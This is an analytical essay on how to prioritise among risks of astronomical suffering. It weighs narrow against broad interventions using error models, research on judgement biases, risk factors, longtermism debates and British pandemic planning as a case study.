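Baumann credits Max Daniel with an objection. Suppose B certainly affects a thousand beings, while A may affect either a thousand or 10⁵⁰. Any non-negligible chance of the larger number makes A vastly more important, so uncertainty widens the gap in importance between them. Baumann replies that the objection holds only if we are certain that B cannot somehow affect the larger number too.

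When both options have some chance of an astronomical effect, their relative importance depends on the ratio of those chances. If the chance is 10 percent for A and 1 percent for B, A is about ten times as important. If B's chance is instead 1 in a million, A is about 100,000 times as important, provided that the astronomical effect is large enough to outweigh everything else. Baumann's argument is therefore strong when both options depend on the same deep uncertainties, and weak when only one has a plausible route to an enormous effect. He says that it may fail for a comparison between AI safety and playing video games. It may also fail when people do not know whether an intervention reduces or increases suffering, because its expected impact could then be close to zero.

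The lognormal model smooths less when estimates are fairly good. With τ = 2, a millionfold gap between two estimates shrinks to a thousandfold gap in expected harm, and the chance that the lower-ranked risk is actually larger is about 0.03 percent. With τ = 4, the gap shrinks to sixteenfold and the chance rises to 14 percent (own arithmetic). Baumann's 10 percent therefore fits a field whose estimates are often wrong by a factor of 50, which seems quite possible for s-risks.

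Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, found an effect like the one Daniel described when he compared efforts to improve the very long-run future with efforts to do good sooner. Allowing for uncertainty about his models and their parameters made the case for long-run efforts more robust, but left it open to the objection that it relies on tiny probabilities of extreme outcomes. A ranking of s-risks can have the same weakness. If nearly all of a risk's expected harm comes from an outcome with an estimated probability of 1 in a million, raising that estimate to 2 in a million nearly doubles the risk's expected harm, and it is hard to imagine evidence about the distant future that would distinguish the two estimates.

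### Experiments on judgement

The model's errors are random, but some errors in human judgement are systematic. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied what happens when a list of possible causes is incomplete. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong. Theirs was for a car that will not start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine, mischief and all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

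Some groups saw a pruned tree, missing three of the six named branches, with a warning that the named categories probably did not cover everything. They should therefore have assigned as much to "all other problems" as people with the full tree assigned to that category and the three missing branches combined. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results.

| Who saw the pruned tree | Missing branches | "Other" should have been | "Other" was |
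|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. The mechanics did a little better than this suggests. Relative to people who saw the full tree, they moved 41 percent of the missing failures to "other", while students with the same pruned tree moved 16 percent (own arithmetic). Both groups of mechanics were small, though, and only 13 mechanics saw the full tree.

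Later experiments support this more qualified reading. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where is the fault in fault-trees*, tested rival explanations and concluded that the main problem is availability, meaning that people judge by the causes that come easily to mind. Ambiguity about which branch a cause belongs to adds to the error.

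This research applies fairly directly to expert lists of risks, which are incomplete by an unknown amount. Experts may even be in a worse position than the mechanics, who could have recalled the missing causes from their work, because nobody can recall a risk that no one has yet described. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches, which is another reason to watch how a list splits its categories.

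Detail can also make a scenario seem likelier than it is. In their 1983 paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second event cannot be more probable than the first, because it is one way for the first to happen. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47 percent for the detailed forecast and 0.14 percent for the general one.

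Of the experiments here, this one is closest to ranking s-risks, because its participants were experts forecasting rare political events. It suggests that a detailed story about one dictatorship could outrank "permanent dictatorship of any kind" if different people assess the two. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves, and seeing both might have alerted some of them to the mistake. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, far fewer people made this kind of mistake when asked how many people out of 100 fitted each description.

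Vinding also warns of belief digitization, the tendency to reason from the most plausible hypothesis as if it were certain. *Belief Digitization* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2022) reports eight studies of it. Participants learned about two hypotheses that fit the same information, one more plausible than the other. They acknowledged that the less plausible one might be true, but ignored it when making predictions.

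To see how this could distort a ranking, suppose analysts think a future government has a 70 percent chance of being stable. Risk X would cause 10 units of harm under a stable government and none under an unstable one. Risk Y would cause 1 unit under a stable government and 50 under an unstable one. Someone who considers only the likelier case ranks X first, although its expected harm is 7 and Y's is 15.7. Analysts who explicitly include both cases in their calculation would avoid this mistake. The experiments are therefore more relevant to informal judgements about what to study than to explicit models.

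*Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) describes how people commonly overestimate the probability of unlikely events and underestimate that of likely ones. Slovic and colleagues report something similar for students and members of the League of Women Voters who estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism (738,000 against 2), but the participants' estimates differed only by a factor of 129 (own arithmetic). They also estimated slightly more deaths from tornadoes than from asthma, though asthma killed 19 times as many people. Estimates like these make harm look more evenly spread than it is, whereas random error makes it look more concentrated. I don't think the experiments show that human biases favour a narrow focus overall.

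Overconfidence has a clearer effect, because it leads people to trust a ranking too much. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give ranges that should contain the true value 98 percent of the time, it falls outside in 20 to 50 percent of cases. Experts can do badly too. Seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range that should have had a 50 percent chance of containing the actual height, and all seven ranges missed it.

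If errors are normally distributed, a miss rate of 20 to 50 percent means that the errors are 1.8 to 3.4 times as large as people believe. In the lognormal model, analysts who believe that τ is 1 expect the 1 percent of risks they rank highest to hold 30 percent of the harm. If they are overconfident to this degree, those risks hold only 9 to 20 percent (own arithmetic).

### When to survey and when to study one scenario

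Research can improve the ranking before anyone commits to it, but it takes time that could be spent working on the risks themselves. In a footnote to his post on uncertainty, Baumann gives the example of someone with ten years to do good, who could spend eight of them looking for an intervention ten times as effective as the current one. The remaining two years would then achieve as much as twenty years of the original work. He assumes that the search succeeds. If it may fail, leaving two years for the original intervention, the search is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 44 percent (own arithmetic).

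A survey of many risks can be worth a similar investment. Suppose a team will study the 1 percent of risks it ranks highest, and that what it achieves is proportional to the harm from those risks multiplied by the time left after the survey. A survey that cuts τ from 4 to 2 raises those risks' share of total harm from 8 to 18 percent, so it is worth up to 58 percent of the team's time. A survey that cuts τ from 2 to 1 is worth up to 39 percent. If the team instead planned to study the top half of the list, cutting τ from 4 to 2 would raise the share of harm covered from 81 to only 92 percent, and would be worth at most 12 percent of the team's time (own arithmetic).

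A survey is therefore most valuable to people who intend to focus on a few risks afterwards, especially if their choice will be hard to reverse. It must also improve the estimates enough to justify the effort. Averaging four independent assessments of each risk halves the random error, but in a small field the assessors have usually read the same papers and talked to each other. Averaging does not remove errors they share about a particular risk.

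In other cases it is better to study one scenario in depth. Research helps a team choose between risks only if it could change the choice. Suppose risk A has an expected harm of 50, and everyone agrees that the true figure is between 40 and 60. The harm from risk B has a 5 percent chance of being 500 and is otherwise 1, so its expected harm is about 26. Given what is known now, the team should work on A. More research on the size of A would not change that, because even 40 is more than 26.

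A detailed study that settled the question about B would be worth much more. The team would have a 5 percent chance of switching to a risk of 500 and a 95 percent chance of staying with A, for an average of 72.5 instead of 50. The study would therefore be worth up to 31 percent of the team's time. A quick survey that could only move the chance of the high figure to somewhere between 2 and 8 percent would not change the team's choice, because B does not overtake A until that chance reaches 9.8 percent (own arithmetic). The best scenario to investigate in detail may thus be one that currently ranks second or tenth, if its estimate is very uncertain and one study could settle it.

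Studying one case can also teach people about others. If many wars escalate in the same way, a close study of one could improve the estimates for all of them, whereas a survey with a page on each war might miss the mechanism. The work could also show which assumptions fail under close examination, and so how much to trust the rest of the list. The scenario doesn't have to be the worst one, since a well-documented case with a common mechanism may teach more than a worse case about which little can be learned.

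Vinding expects broad research on priorities to reveal both the general shape of the distribution and the worst sources within it. The first seems a more realistic aim for a survey, since finding out whether a particular source is as bad as it looks often takes detailed work. A sensible approach is to survey the risks first, then study in detail the few whose rank is both important and uncertain, revising the ranking after each study.

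### Unknown risks and unawareness

A survey can rank only the risks it includes. If the known risks account for half of all expected harm, the top 1 percent of the list in the τ = 2 example accounts for 9 percent of the total instead of 18. Missing risks are therefore a reason to be modest about how much of the harm is being addressed, but they do not change the order of the known risks. They also raise the practical question of how much time to spend looking for new risks.

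In the same example, if unknown risks resemble known ones, about 1 in 60 would exceed the average true harm of the risks at the edge of the top 1 percent (own arithmetic). Looking for them is worthwhile if describing a new risk takes little time, say a week, and researchers can recognise a bad one. If describing each risk takes a year, most of the effort would go to risks too mild to justify it. But the unknown risks could be milder than the known ones, because people have looked hardest for the worst risks, or more severe, because the worst risks depend on technology that nobody has imagined.

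Forecasting research helps little with these questions. Tarsney notes that even well-qualified experts often predict political and economic events poorly, and that their accuracy declines as they look further ahead. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's data, experts' accuracy fell towards chance over several years but remained significantly above it. Tarsney knows of no set of forecasts made more than a century ahead that would allow a similar test, so the value of τ for the distant future is a guess.

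Anthony DiGiovanni raised a more basic doubt in the essay series *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025). People who try to do good for all future beings are unaware of many possible consequences of their actions and know others only in vague outline. DiGiovanni argues that they have no good basis for a precise expected value that includes what they have not conceived of, and should use a range of values instead. If each of two options comes out ahead on some reasonable values in that range, neither is better in expectation. They are not equal either, since a small improvement to one would not make it better than the other.

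For risks, this would mean that many pairs cannot be ranked, even as a best guess. Suppose the expected harm of risk A could reasonably be anywhere from 1 to 1,000, and that of risk B anywhere from 5 to 300. A Bayesian would choose a probability distribution for each and compare the averages. Someone who accepts DiGiovanni's argument would say that the evidence does not favour any one distribution over the others, so the comparison has no answer.

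One reply is that people have to act anyway, and whatever they choose to study, they are treating it as at least as important as the alternatives, so they might as well make the best estimate they can. But having to choose doesn't give them the missing evidence, and someone may pick a risk for other reasons, such as their own skills, without believing that it is the largest. Another reply is that the unknown considerations are as likely to favour one option as the other, so they cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that having no idea which option they favour is different from having evidence that they balance. Tarsney does not choose between these positions in his paper, because he assumes that rational people assign precise probabilities.

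The doubt is weaker when the same unknowns affect both risks. Suppose we can't estimate the number of future beings to within a factor of a million, but risk A would harm two to five times as many of them as risk B, and equally badly. Then A ranks above B whatever the number is, even though the possible harm from each spans an enormous range. For this reason, rankings are more likely to hold between risks in one kind of future, such as two forms of animal farming, than between risks as different as sadistic dictators and animal life on distant planets.

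Ben-Haim offers a way to choose without probabilities. A decision maker sets the smallest acceptable result and picks the option that would still achieve it under the largest error. For a single option, this robustness is

(estimate − smallest acceptable result) / error scale

Suppose a project on one risk has an estimated benefit of 100 and an error scale of 40, and a project on another has an estimate of 60 and a scale of 10. If the team needs a benefit of at least 20, the robustness is 2 for the first project and 4 for the second, so it should choose the second. If it needs at least 50, the figures are 1.25 and 1, so it should choose the first (own arithmetic). The choice depends on a requirement the team must set itself and on the relative sizes of the errors, which are hard to judge when the errors come from consequences nobody has thought of.

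If DiGiovanni is right, the case for a narrow focus is weaker, because nobody could show that the chosen risks are the worst. But his argument doesn't show that a broad approach is better. Raising general concern for suffering or improving international cooperation would also have unforeseen consequences, and there may be more of them the more parts of the future such a measure affects.

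## Measures that act on many risks at once

The allocation model assumed that work on one risk does nothing for the others. That holds for a sea wall, but courts that can restrain a sadistic ruler may also restrain a company that mistreats digital minds. Vinding's essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering illustrates what such overlap could mean with two figures. In one, people put all their additional resources into the worst three percent of sources of suffering. In the other, they target many different sources, achieve less against the very worst, and still prevent more suffering in total. One formula covers both figures:

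harm prevented = H × c × r

H is the total expected harm, c is the share of that harm a measure applies to, and r is the proportion of that share it removes.

In the earlier example of 100 risks with weights of 1/i, the top three hold 35 percent of the harm, so a narrow measure that cuts their harm by a tenth prevents 3.5 percent of the total. A broad measure that reaches all 100 risks prevents as much if it cuts the harm from each by 3.5 percent, so it can be almost three times weaker on each risk than the narrow measure is on its targets. With a heavier tail, the top three hold a larger share of the harm, and the broad measure must cut each risk by more to match the narrow one (own arithmetic).

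| Distribution of expected harm | Held by the worst 3% | Removal rate across all risks that matches removing 10% from the worst 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (thin tail) | 14% | 1.4% |
| 100 risks with weights of 1/i | 35% | 3.5% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Pareto, a = 1.16 (the "80/20 rule") | 62% | 6.2% |
| Pareto, a = 1.05 | 85% | 8.5% |

Even in the last row, a broad measure can be the better choice, but only if it is nearly as effective against each risk as the narrow one.

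Vinding's broad strategy reduces some risks more than others, so its total effect is the sum of the harm it removes from each. Suppose it removes 2 percent of the harm from the top three of the 100 risks and 5 percent from the other 97. It then prevents 3.9 percent of the total, more than the narrow measure does, even though it removes only a fifth as much of the harm from the top three. If it removes only 4 percent from the other 97, it prevents 3.3 percent, less than the narrow measure (own arithmetic). Vinding offers his figures only as a possibility and says that they exaggerate what either strategy could achieve. He does not estimate the removal rates, and the result depends on them as much as on how heavy the tail is.

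### Many targets and many means

Vinding supports a broad strategy both because easy work remains on many risks and because some actions reduce suffering from many sources at once. These reasons support quite different plans. Doing the easy work on twenty risks takes twenty projects that compete for a group's time, whereas a single measure that helps against all twenty avoids that trade-off.

Many different measures can also serve a single purpose. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) discuss how to lower the risk of a war between great powers, chiefly because it could become nuclear. Possible measures include settling regional conflicts among smaller states before they spread, protecting democracy in the great powers, and promoting cultural exchange between them. An organisation that did all of this would look broad from its list of projects, but it would mainly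 be trying to prevent one kind of catastrophe.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead introduced the usual terms for efforts to influence the far future, "broad" and "targeted". In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), he wrote that broad approaches rely on the unforeseeable benefits that spread from an improvement, while targeted approaches aim at more specific effects. Better education for talented young people is very broad, deflecting an asteroid is very targeted, and teaching children to be good stewards of the future falls somewhere in between. In a talk the same year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, he described the choice as between focusing on specific pivotal challenges and on humanity's general capacity to deal with whatever comes.

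People soon used "broad" in several senses. The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* gives distributing bed nets as an example of a narrow intervention, because nets save lives in one way, by stopping mosquito bites. Wiblin (2015), in *What is a ‘broad intervention’ and what is a ‘narrow intervention’?*, reports that people typically class a bed-net charity as broad, because they think of its goal as general human empowerment. Both descriptions are reasonable, since a net protects a child from only one disease, and a child who stays healthy may go on to do many different things.

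Wiblin separates six distinctions that people conflate. An intervention may have a long or a short causal path to its goal, and many paths or few. It may work in a wide variety of futures or in only one unlikely future. Its path may have many weak steps or few, and these may come early or late. Finally, a single route may branch into many, or many routes may narrow to a few. In a comment on Wiblin's post, Cotton-Barratt (2015) used "indirect" and "direct" for long and short paths and kept "broad" and "narrow" for many and few. He was particularly suspicious of interventions that are both indirect and narrow, because one mistake in the reasoning can destroy the whole effect.

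A plan with five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of working, succeeds 33 percent of the time. With three independent paths of this kind, at least one succeeds 70 percent of the time. But if all three start with the same step, such as passing a law, and that step has only a 20 percent chance of working, the chance that any path succeeds falls to 16 percent (own arithmetic). Wiblin's real example of such a bottleneck is lobbying for a change in education policy, which may do good in many ways, but only after the law has changed.

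None of this determines c, the share of harm that a measure reaches. A plan with a dozen independent paths to preventing one dictatorship is robust, but its c is small. Wiblin's closest distinction to c is whether a path works in a wide variety of futures. But the futures need to be weighted by harm, because a measure that works in 90 percent of them and fails in the worst tenth may reach very little of the harm.

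### The altruist of 1800

Supporters of broad measures often appeal to history. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads about a telephone in a forward-looking novel and wants later generations to have rapid long-distance communication. Designing one would be pointless, because this person knows almost nothing about how it could work. They could help the people who might eventually build one by teaching, or by defending science against political and religious threats.

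Brian Tomasik, whom the EA Forum entry quotes, makes a similar argument about an altruist in 1800 who knows nothing of game theory, modern biology or computation. This person would almost certainly choose the wrong specific issue to work on for the benefit of later centuries. World peace, philosophical reflection, better institutions and wisdom would have been better guesses. The writer Gwern Branwen, also quoted there, gives the example of an Englishman in 1500 who spends his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse because he wants to prevent the destruction of humanity. He would have done more good by contributing a little to science or economic growth.

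These stories compare a specific guess that fails with a broad effort that the storyteller assumes would have succeeded, but nobody has measured how much a peace campaigner in 1800 changed the twentieth century. Some targeted efforts of the period also did very well. British abolitionists who concentrated on the slave trade won a ban in 1807, though they were fighting a harm they could already see. The historical argument is therefore fairly good evidence against guessing at distant harms, but much weaker evidence against targeted work in general.

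Beckstead also told the telephone story about a different subject, infinitely good outcomes. The story applies only if later people will want the thing in question and be far better at producing it, and if nobody can do much about it directly now. It is doubtful that later people will want to solve the problem of s-risks, since extreme suffering may come about because the people in power do not mind it. Elsewhere in the dissertation, Beckstead says that future people can usually fix a problem we leave to them, but that if values change, they may no longer regard it as a problem. For s-risks, his story therefore supports improving values more than it supports making future people richer or more capable.

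In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord replied to the historical argument. According to the EA Forum entry, he argues that most of today's existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly bad irreversible outcome) comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that the risks humanity poses to itself overtook natural ones only with the development of the atomic bomb. If he is right, a person in 1500 had no large man-made risk to target, while a person today can work on arms control for existing weapons.

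This reply is strong for nuclear war and weaker for s-risks. Many s-risks depend on technology that nobody has built, such as starships for settlers, so an s-risk researcher is closer to the position of the altruist of 1800 than an arms negotiator is. But the reply is still somewhat persuasive where a dangerous trend is already visible, such as the growth of factory farming.

Ord also replies that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more money than targeted work, so people who disagree about the merits of the two should still favour targeted work at present. How much the funding gap matters depends on how quickly returns diminish. If one of two otherwise equal problems has 10,000 times the funding of the other, the next dollar does 10,000 times as much good on the neglected one under logarithmic returns, and 100 times as much under square-root returns (own arithmetic).

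The comparison depends on what counts as broad work. If the total includes all spending on education and science, people spend most of that money for other reasons, and much of it may do little to prevent catastrophes. If only a thousandth of it helps prevent them, the 10,000-fold funding gap shrinks to tenfold. Ord's reply also doesn't help choose between targeted work on s-risks and the broad measures that Vinding recommends, because few people work on either.

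Vinding's main example of a broad measure is movement building, which means increasing the number of people who want to reduce suffering and the resources they have. He expects it to act indirectly on many sources of suffering, make the easy work on each of them possible, and improve knowledge of which sources are worst. Suppose each recruit does ten years of useful research that nobody would otherwise have done. A year of recruiting then matches a year of research if it has a 1 in 10 chance of bringing in one such person (own arithmetic). It is hard to find recruits whose work nobody would otherwise have done, and a larger field also leaves less easy work for each new member.

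Whether a movement is broad depends on which risks its members work on. If all the recruits study the same three s-risks, the movement addresses only the harm from those three. A movement could also spread its founders' mistakes. Wiblin warns that people who describe their work as broad or robust usually ignore the uncertainty about whether its later effects are good or bad. Vinding hopes that new members will correct mistaken priorities, which is more likely if the movement recruits people who disagree with it.

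### Baumann's risk factors

In *Risk factors for s-risks*, a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, Baumann proposed studying risk factors as a middle course between single scenarios and general movement building. A risk factor is a condition that makes harms more likely or more severe without being such a harm itself. Baumann borrowed the idea from disaster prevention, where poor governance does not cause an earthquake but can increase the damage by obstructing the response. He considers individual scenarios highly speculative, and studying risk factors avoids having to choose among them.

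Advanced technology, including the capacity for space colonisation, is the most basic of Baumann's factors, because suffering on an astronomical scale is hardly possible without it. He does not regard technology as bad in itself, since it increases the potential for both good and harm.

Another factor is a lack of effort to prevent s-risks. A civilisation may have the means to avoid enormous suffering but not use them, because its members don't care about the victims or don't know that the victims suffer. This matters most for incidental s-risks, because modest concern might be enough to prevent them.

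Weak security and law enforcement matter more for agential s-risks. Some people will probably always want to hurt others, and how much harm they can do depends on whether anyone can stop them.

The last factor is polarisation and divergence of values. Groups with very different values find it harder to compromise, and hostility between them can lead to threats and escalating conflict. Hostility may also keep them from agreeing on protections that each would accept separately.

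*The Emergence of Risks*, a report from IRGC, an organisation that studies risk governance, applies a similar approach to ordinary emerging risks. It describes twelve generic factors that contribute to risks in many domains, to help practitioners anticipate such risks and manage them early. Several of the factors are psychological, social or economic. It is a separate question whether acting on shared factors prevents more harm than acting on single risks.

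The coverage formula can be used to compare a measure that acts on many risks with a project that targets one. In the invented example with 13 mechanisms, the five agential ones each accounted for 12 percent of the expected harm. A security measure that removes 5 percent of the harm from each of the five prevents 3 percent of the total. A project that removes 20 percent of the harm from only one of them, threats, prevents 2.4 percent (own arithmetic). The security measure prevents slightly more harm overall, although it is four times weaker against threats.

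### When several factors coincide

Baumann worries most about futures in which several factors occur together, because their combined effect may be greater than the sum of their separate effects. For example, sadistic people do limited damage while the police function, and a collapse of law enforcement does limited damage when technology is primitive. But the damage could be vast if law enforcement collapsed and sadistic people had advanced technology.

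Suppose each of the four factors has an independent 20 percent chance of being present and multiplies suffering by ten when it is. If a future with none of them contains 1 unit of suffering, a future with all four contains 10,000 (own arithmetic).

| Factors present | Probability | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 0.7% |
| One | 41% | 7% |
| Two | 15% | 25% |
| Three | 2.6% | 42% |
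| Four | 0.2% | 26% |

When factors multiply harm, futures with at least three factors account for 68 percent of the expected harm, with a combined probability of 2.7 percent. If each factor instead added 9 units to a baseline of 1, those futures would account for only 9 percent. Multiplicative harm therefore supports focusing on a small part of the risk space, as advocates of a narrow focus expect.

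People need not use narrow measures even when harm is concentrated in a few scenarios. In the multiplicative case, halving the probability of any one factor prevents 32 percent of the expected harm, compared with 11 percent in the additive case. A measure that helps only in futures with at least three factors, such as a plan for rescuing victims after everything else has failed, would have to remove 47 percent of the harm in those futures to prevent as much. In the extreme case where suffering arises only if all four factors are present, halving the probability of any one factor halves the expected harm, so people can choose the cheapest of four quite different measures (own arithmetic).

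The small region matters for the design of a broad measure. In the example with the table, 80 percent of the benefit from reducing polarisation comes from futures in which at least two of the other three factors are present. Suppose a dialogue programme halves the probability of polarisation, but only where at most one of the other factors is present, because the programme needs functioning courts and a cooperative public. It would then prevent about 6 percent of the expected harm, compared with 32 percent if it worked in all futures (own arithmetic). It would be better to look for measures that still work when other protections have failed, even if they seem less effective in normal times.

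Nobody has estimated how much Baumann's factors multiply one another. The factors may also be correlated, since polarisation can weaken law enforcement and lawlessness can deepen polarisation. As in Baumann's lognormal model, correlation would concentrate the harm further, but a measure against one factor may then also reduce another.

### How many ways there are to improve the far future

The case for broad measures is stronger if many kinds of action can reduce the harm. Greaves and Tarsney examine a similar question about longtermism, roughly the view that impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. They note that the standard argument for longtermism relies on a short list of existential risks from technology, such as nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics. This argument supports what they call minimal longtermism, the view that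 philanthropists, some policymakers and people choosing careers should direct significantly more resources to those few risks.

Expansive longtermism makes the stronger claims that many different kinds of action would greatly improve the far future, that effects on the far future determine which option is best in nearly all decisions, and that both would remain true for decades even if society devoted vastly more resources to the far future. Greaves and Tarsney do not reject this view, but they find the arguments for it significantly more speculative.

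They think several indirect measures against technological risks are promising. Better education could help voters and officials understand nuclear or climate policy, and better forecasting could reveal dangers earlier. Governments and charities already spend heavily on many such goals because these goals also benefit people now. Forecasting remains neglected, though, and many health systems in poor countries lack resources. Apart from reducing existential risk, the measures they find most plausible are funds that invest money for future altruists to spend, and settling space.

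They are much less sure about attempts to permanently improve moral values or political institutions. People have pursued these aims for thousands of years in competing directions, and there is no clear reason why an improvement would last, whereas extinction is permanent. This is a serious difficulty for the broad measures that Vinding and Baumann favour, but less so for new questions on which fewer people have fixed opinions, such as the legal status of artificial minds. Even on these questions, a good law could be repealed long before it protects many beings.

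Greaves and Tarsney also discuss what they call the many levers argument. Economic growth, population size, education and social norms all probably make some difference to the far future, and nearly every choice affects at least one of them. A nutritious breakfast, for example, may make a person more productive and so very slightly increase economic growth. The argument suggests that the far future could be at stake in ordinary decisions, even if no one knows whether faster growth would be good or bad in the long run. But a person choosing a broad measure needs to know whether its long-run effects would be good or bad.

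As spending on existential risk grows, the best approach may also shift from targeted measures to mostly broad ones. In one of their illustrations, society spends 0.001 percent of world GDP on reducing existential risk, and returns are logarithmic. If an extra dollar of this spending does ten times as much good as a dollar given to people in extreme poverty, the best level of spending is about 0.25 percent of world GDP. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71 percent. They then describe a future in which returns to targeted work, such as arms control, fall so quickly that after a modest investment, the best remaining ways to reduce existential risk are good government, education and general prosperity. They find this somewhat more plausible than a society in which most people work on asteroid defence, AI safety and counterterrorism.

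### Measures that reduce some risks and increase others

The broad measures discussed so far help a little with every risk they reach, but others would make certain risks worse. Suppose a measure reduces harm by 5 percent across risks that account for two thirds of total expected harm, and increases it by 12 percent across the rest. Total expected harm then rises by 0.7 percent (own arithmetic), even though the measure reduces the risks that account for most of it.

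Greaves and Tarsney list space settlement among the promising ways to improve the far future, while Baumann lists the capacity for it among his risk factors. Greaves and Tarsney assume that human extinction would be very bad in expectation, and Baumann does not start from that assumption. One researcher might therefore see a policy that speeds up settlement as a broad improvement, while another sees it as a broad increase in risk.

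The Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* argues that the direction of a measure's effect can be unclear even for people who care only about suffering. Discussions of s-risks usually focus on the suffering human civilisation might cause, but a civilisation that can cause suffering on that scale can probably also prevent it, including suffering that alien civilisations would otherwise cause. The distribution of humanity's impact therefore has two tails. According to the essay, the harmful tail is somewhat larger, and the beneficial tail would shrink greatly if no other civilisation came within our reach.

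In the essay's simple model, N civilisations together cause an amount S of suffering. Without further information, the model treats humanity as a random member of the group, so humanity causes S/N in expectation. Very different distributions can have that same average. Similarly, the average person adds to animal suffering by eating meat, but some people reduce it through animal advocacy.

If both tails matter, a measure should be good in both. Generic efforts to prevent human extinction may not be, because they preserve humanity's ability to cause s-risks as well as its ability to stop alien ones. The essay favours better values and more cooperation, which should make human-caused s-risks less likely and make human settlement, if it happens, better than the alien alternative. It suggests that considering both tails might include roughly the lowest and highest 15 percent of outcomes, a much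 larger share than Vinding's three percent.

The essay also quotes estimates by Lukas Finnveden that rest on the self-indication assumption, which treats one's own existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. He estimates that, on average, other civilisations would already have colonised 95 percent of the reachable universe when settlers from Earth arrived. Humans would settle the remaining 5 percent. Without them, other civilisations would eventually colonise about 70 percent of that remainder (3.5 percent of the reachable universe), and about 30 percent of it (1.5 percent of the reachable universe) would stay empty.

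If humans caused as much suffering per unit of space as other civilisations, their expansion would add the suffering in the extra 1.5 percent of space. If they caused a tenth less, the increase would be a third smaller. If they caused less than 70 percent as much, their expansion would reduce total suffering (own derivation). These numbers support the essay's conclusion that the quality of human civilisation matters a great deal compared with whether it expands. But they are extremely speculative, and if the universe is otherwise empty, all the suffering that human settlers cause is additional.

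A related dispute concerns maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom regards the rule as neutral between broad and targeted methods. Beckstead preferred to focus on trajectory changes, which are lasting changes in how the world develops. Preventing extinction is an extreme example. He thought that people could study specific existential risks in detail, but that smaller trajectory changes were too numerous and unpredictable for that. Better education, science or political systems might produce many of these smaller changes, but no one could say which ones.

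Greaves and Tarsney note that several writers argued in 2022 that existential risk is a more useful concept in practice than longtermism, even if longtermism is true. The debate has since continued, and *How to make the future better* includes proposals that would matter even if humanity were certain to survive. One is to delay widespread space settlement and resource extraction. Otherwise, a country or company with a temporary technological lead could claim enough resources to dominate the others without military action, and the allocation of resources beyond the solar system could have very long-lasting effects.

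Bostrom's rule works better the closer surviving futures come to the best they could achieve, unless improving those futures is much harder than preventing catastrophe. Suppose the chance of existential catastrophe is 10 percent and an average surviving future achieves 20 percent of its potential value. Lowering the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point raises the expected value of the future by 0.2 points, while raising the average from 20 to 21 percent adds 0.9 points. If surviving futures achieved 90 percent on average, each one-point improvement would add 0.9 points (own arithmetic).

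Maxipok is also a poor guide for people who give priority to preventing suffering, because it treats all OK outcomes alike. Suppose a surviving civilisation contains 10²⁰ beings who nearly all flourish, while one in a million suffers extremely. This could count as an OK outcome despite containing 100 trillion victims. To decide whether a broad measure reduces s-risks, a researcher has to compare such futures with one another.

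## Pandemic planning around one disease and around many

Covid-19 was a rare real-world test of the choice between a narrow and a broad plan. Before 2020, the British government prepared for a pandemic of one disease, influenza, while the World Health Organization (WHO) guided research with a short list of dangerous diseases. Both approaches have since become broader.

### Why Britain prepared for influenza

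British officials plan for emergencies with "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which describe how bad one kind of emergency could plausibly get. According to *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2024), officials grouped similar risks and chose one scenario for each group. The scenario had to represent the consequences that planners might face and be likely enough to include. In 2014 and 2016, officials excluded anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. In 2019, they set the minimum at 1 in 100,000 over one to two years.

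Officials can miss a large risk if they divide it so finely that every part falls below a limit like this. The British assessments avoided this by putting new diseases other than influenza into a single group, but they wrongly chose a very mild scenario for that group.

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: casualties | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Other emerging disease: casualties | Other emerging disease: deaths |
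|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Half the population | 750,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | Half the population | 750,000 | 2,000–10,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | Half the population | 820,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

Influenza was a sensible first choice. It caused five pandemics between 1918 and 2010, and experts throughout the West considered it the greatest large-scale threat to health. Hallett still calls it the biggest predictable risk from any pathogen. The two coronaviruses that had caused serious outbreaks seemed far less dangerous. SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003, and MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome), which appeared in 2012, has killed 866.

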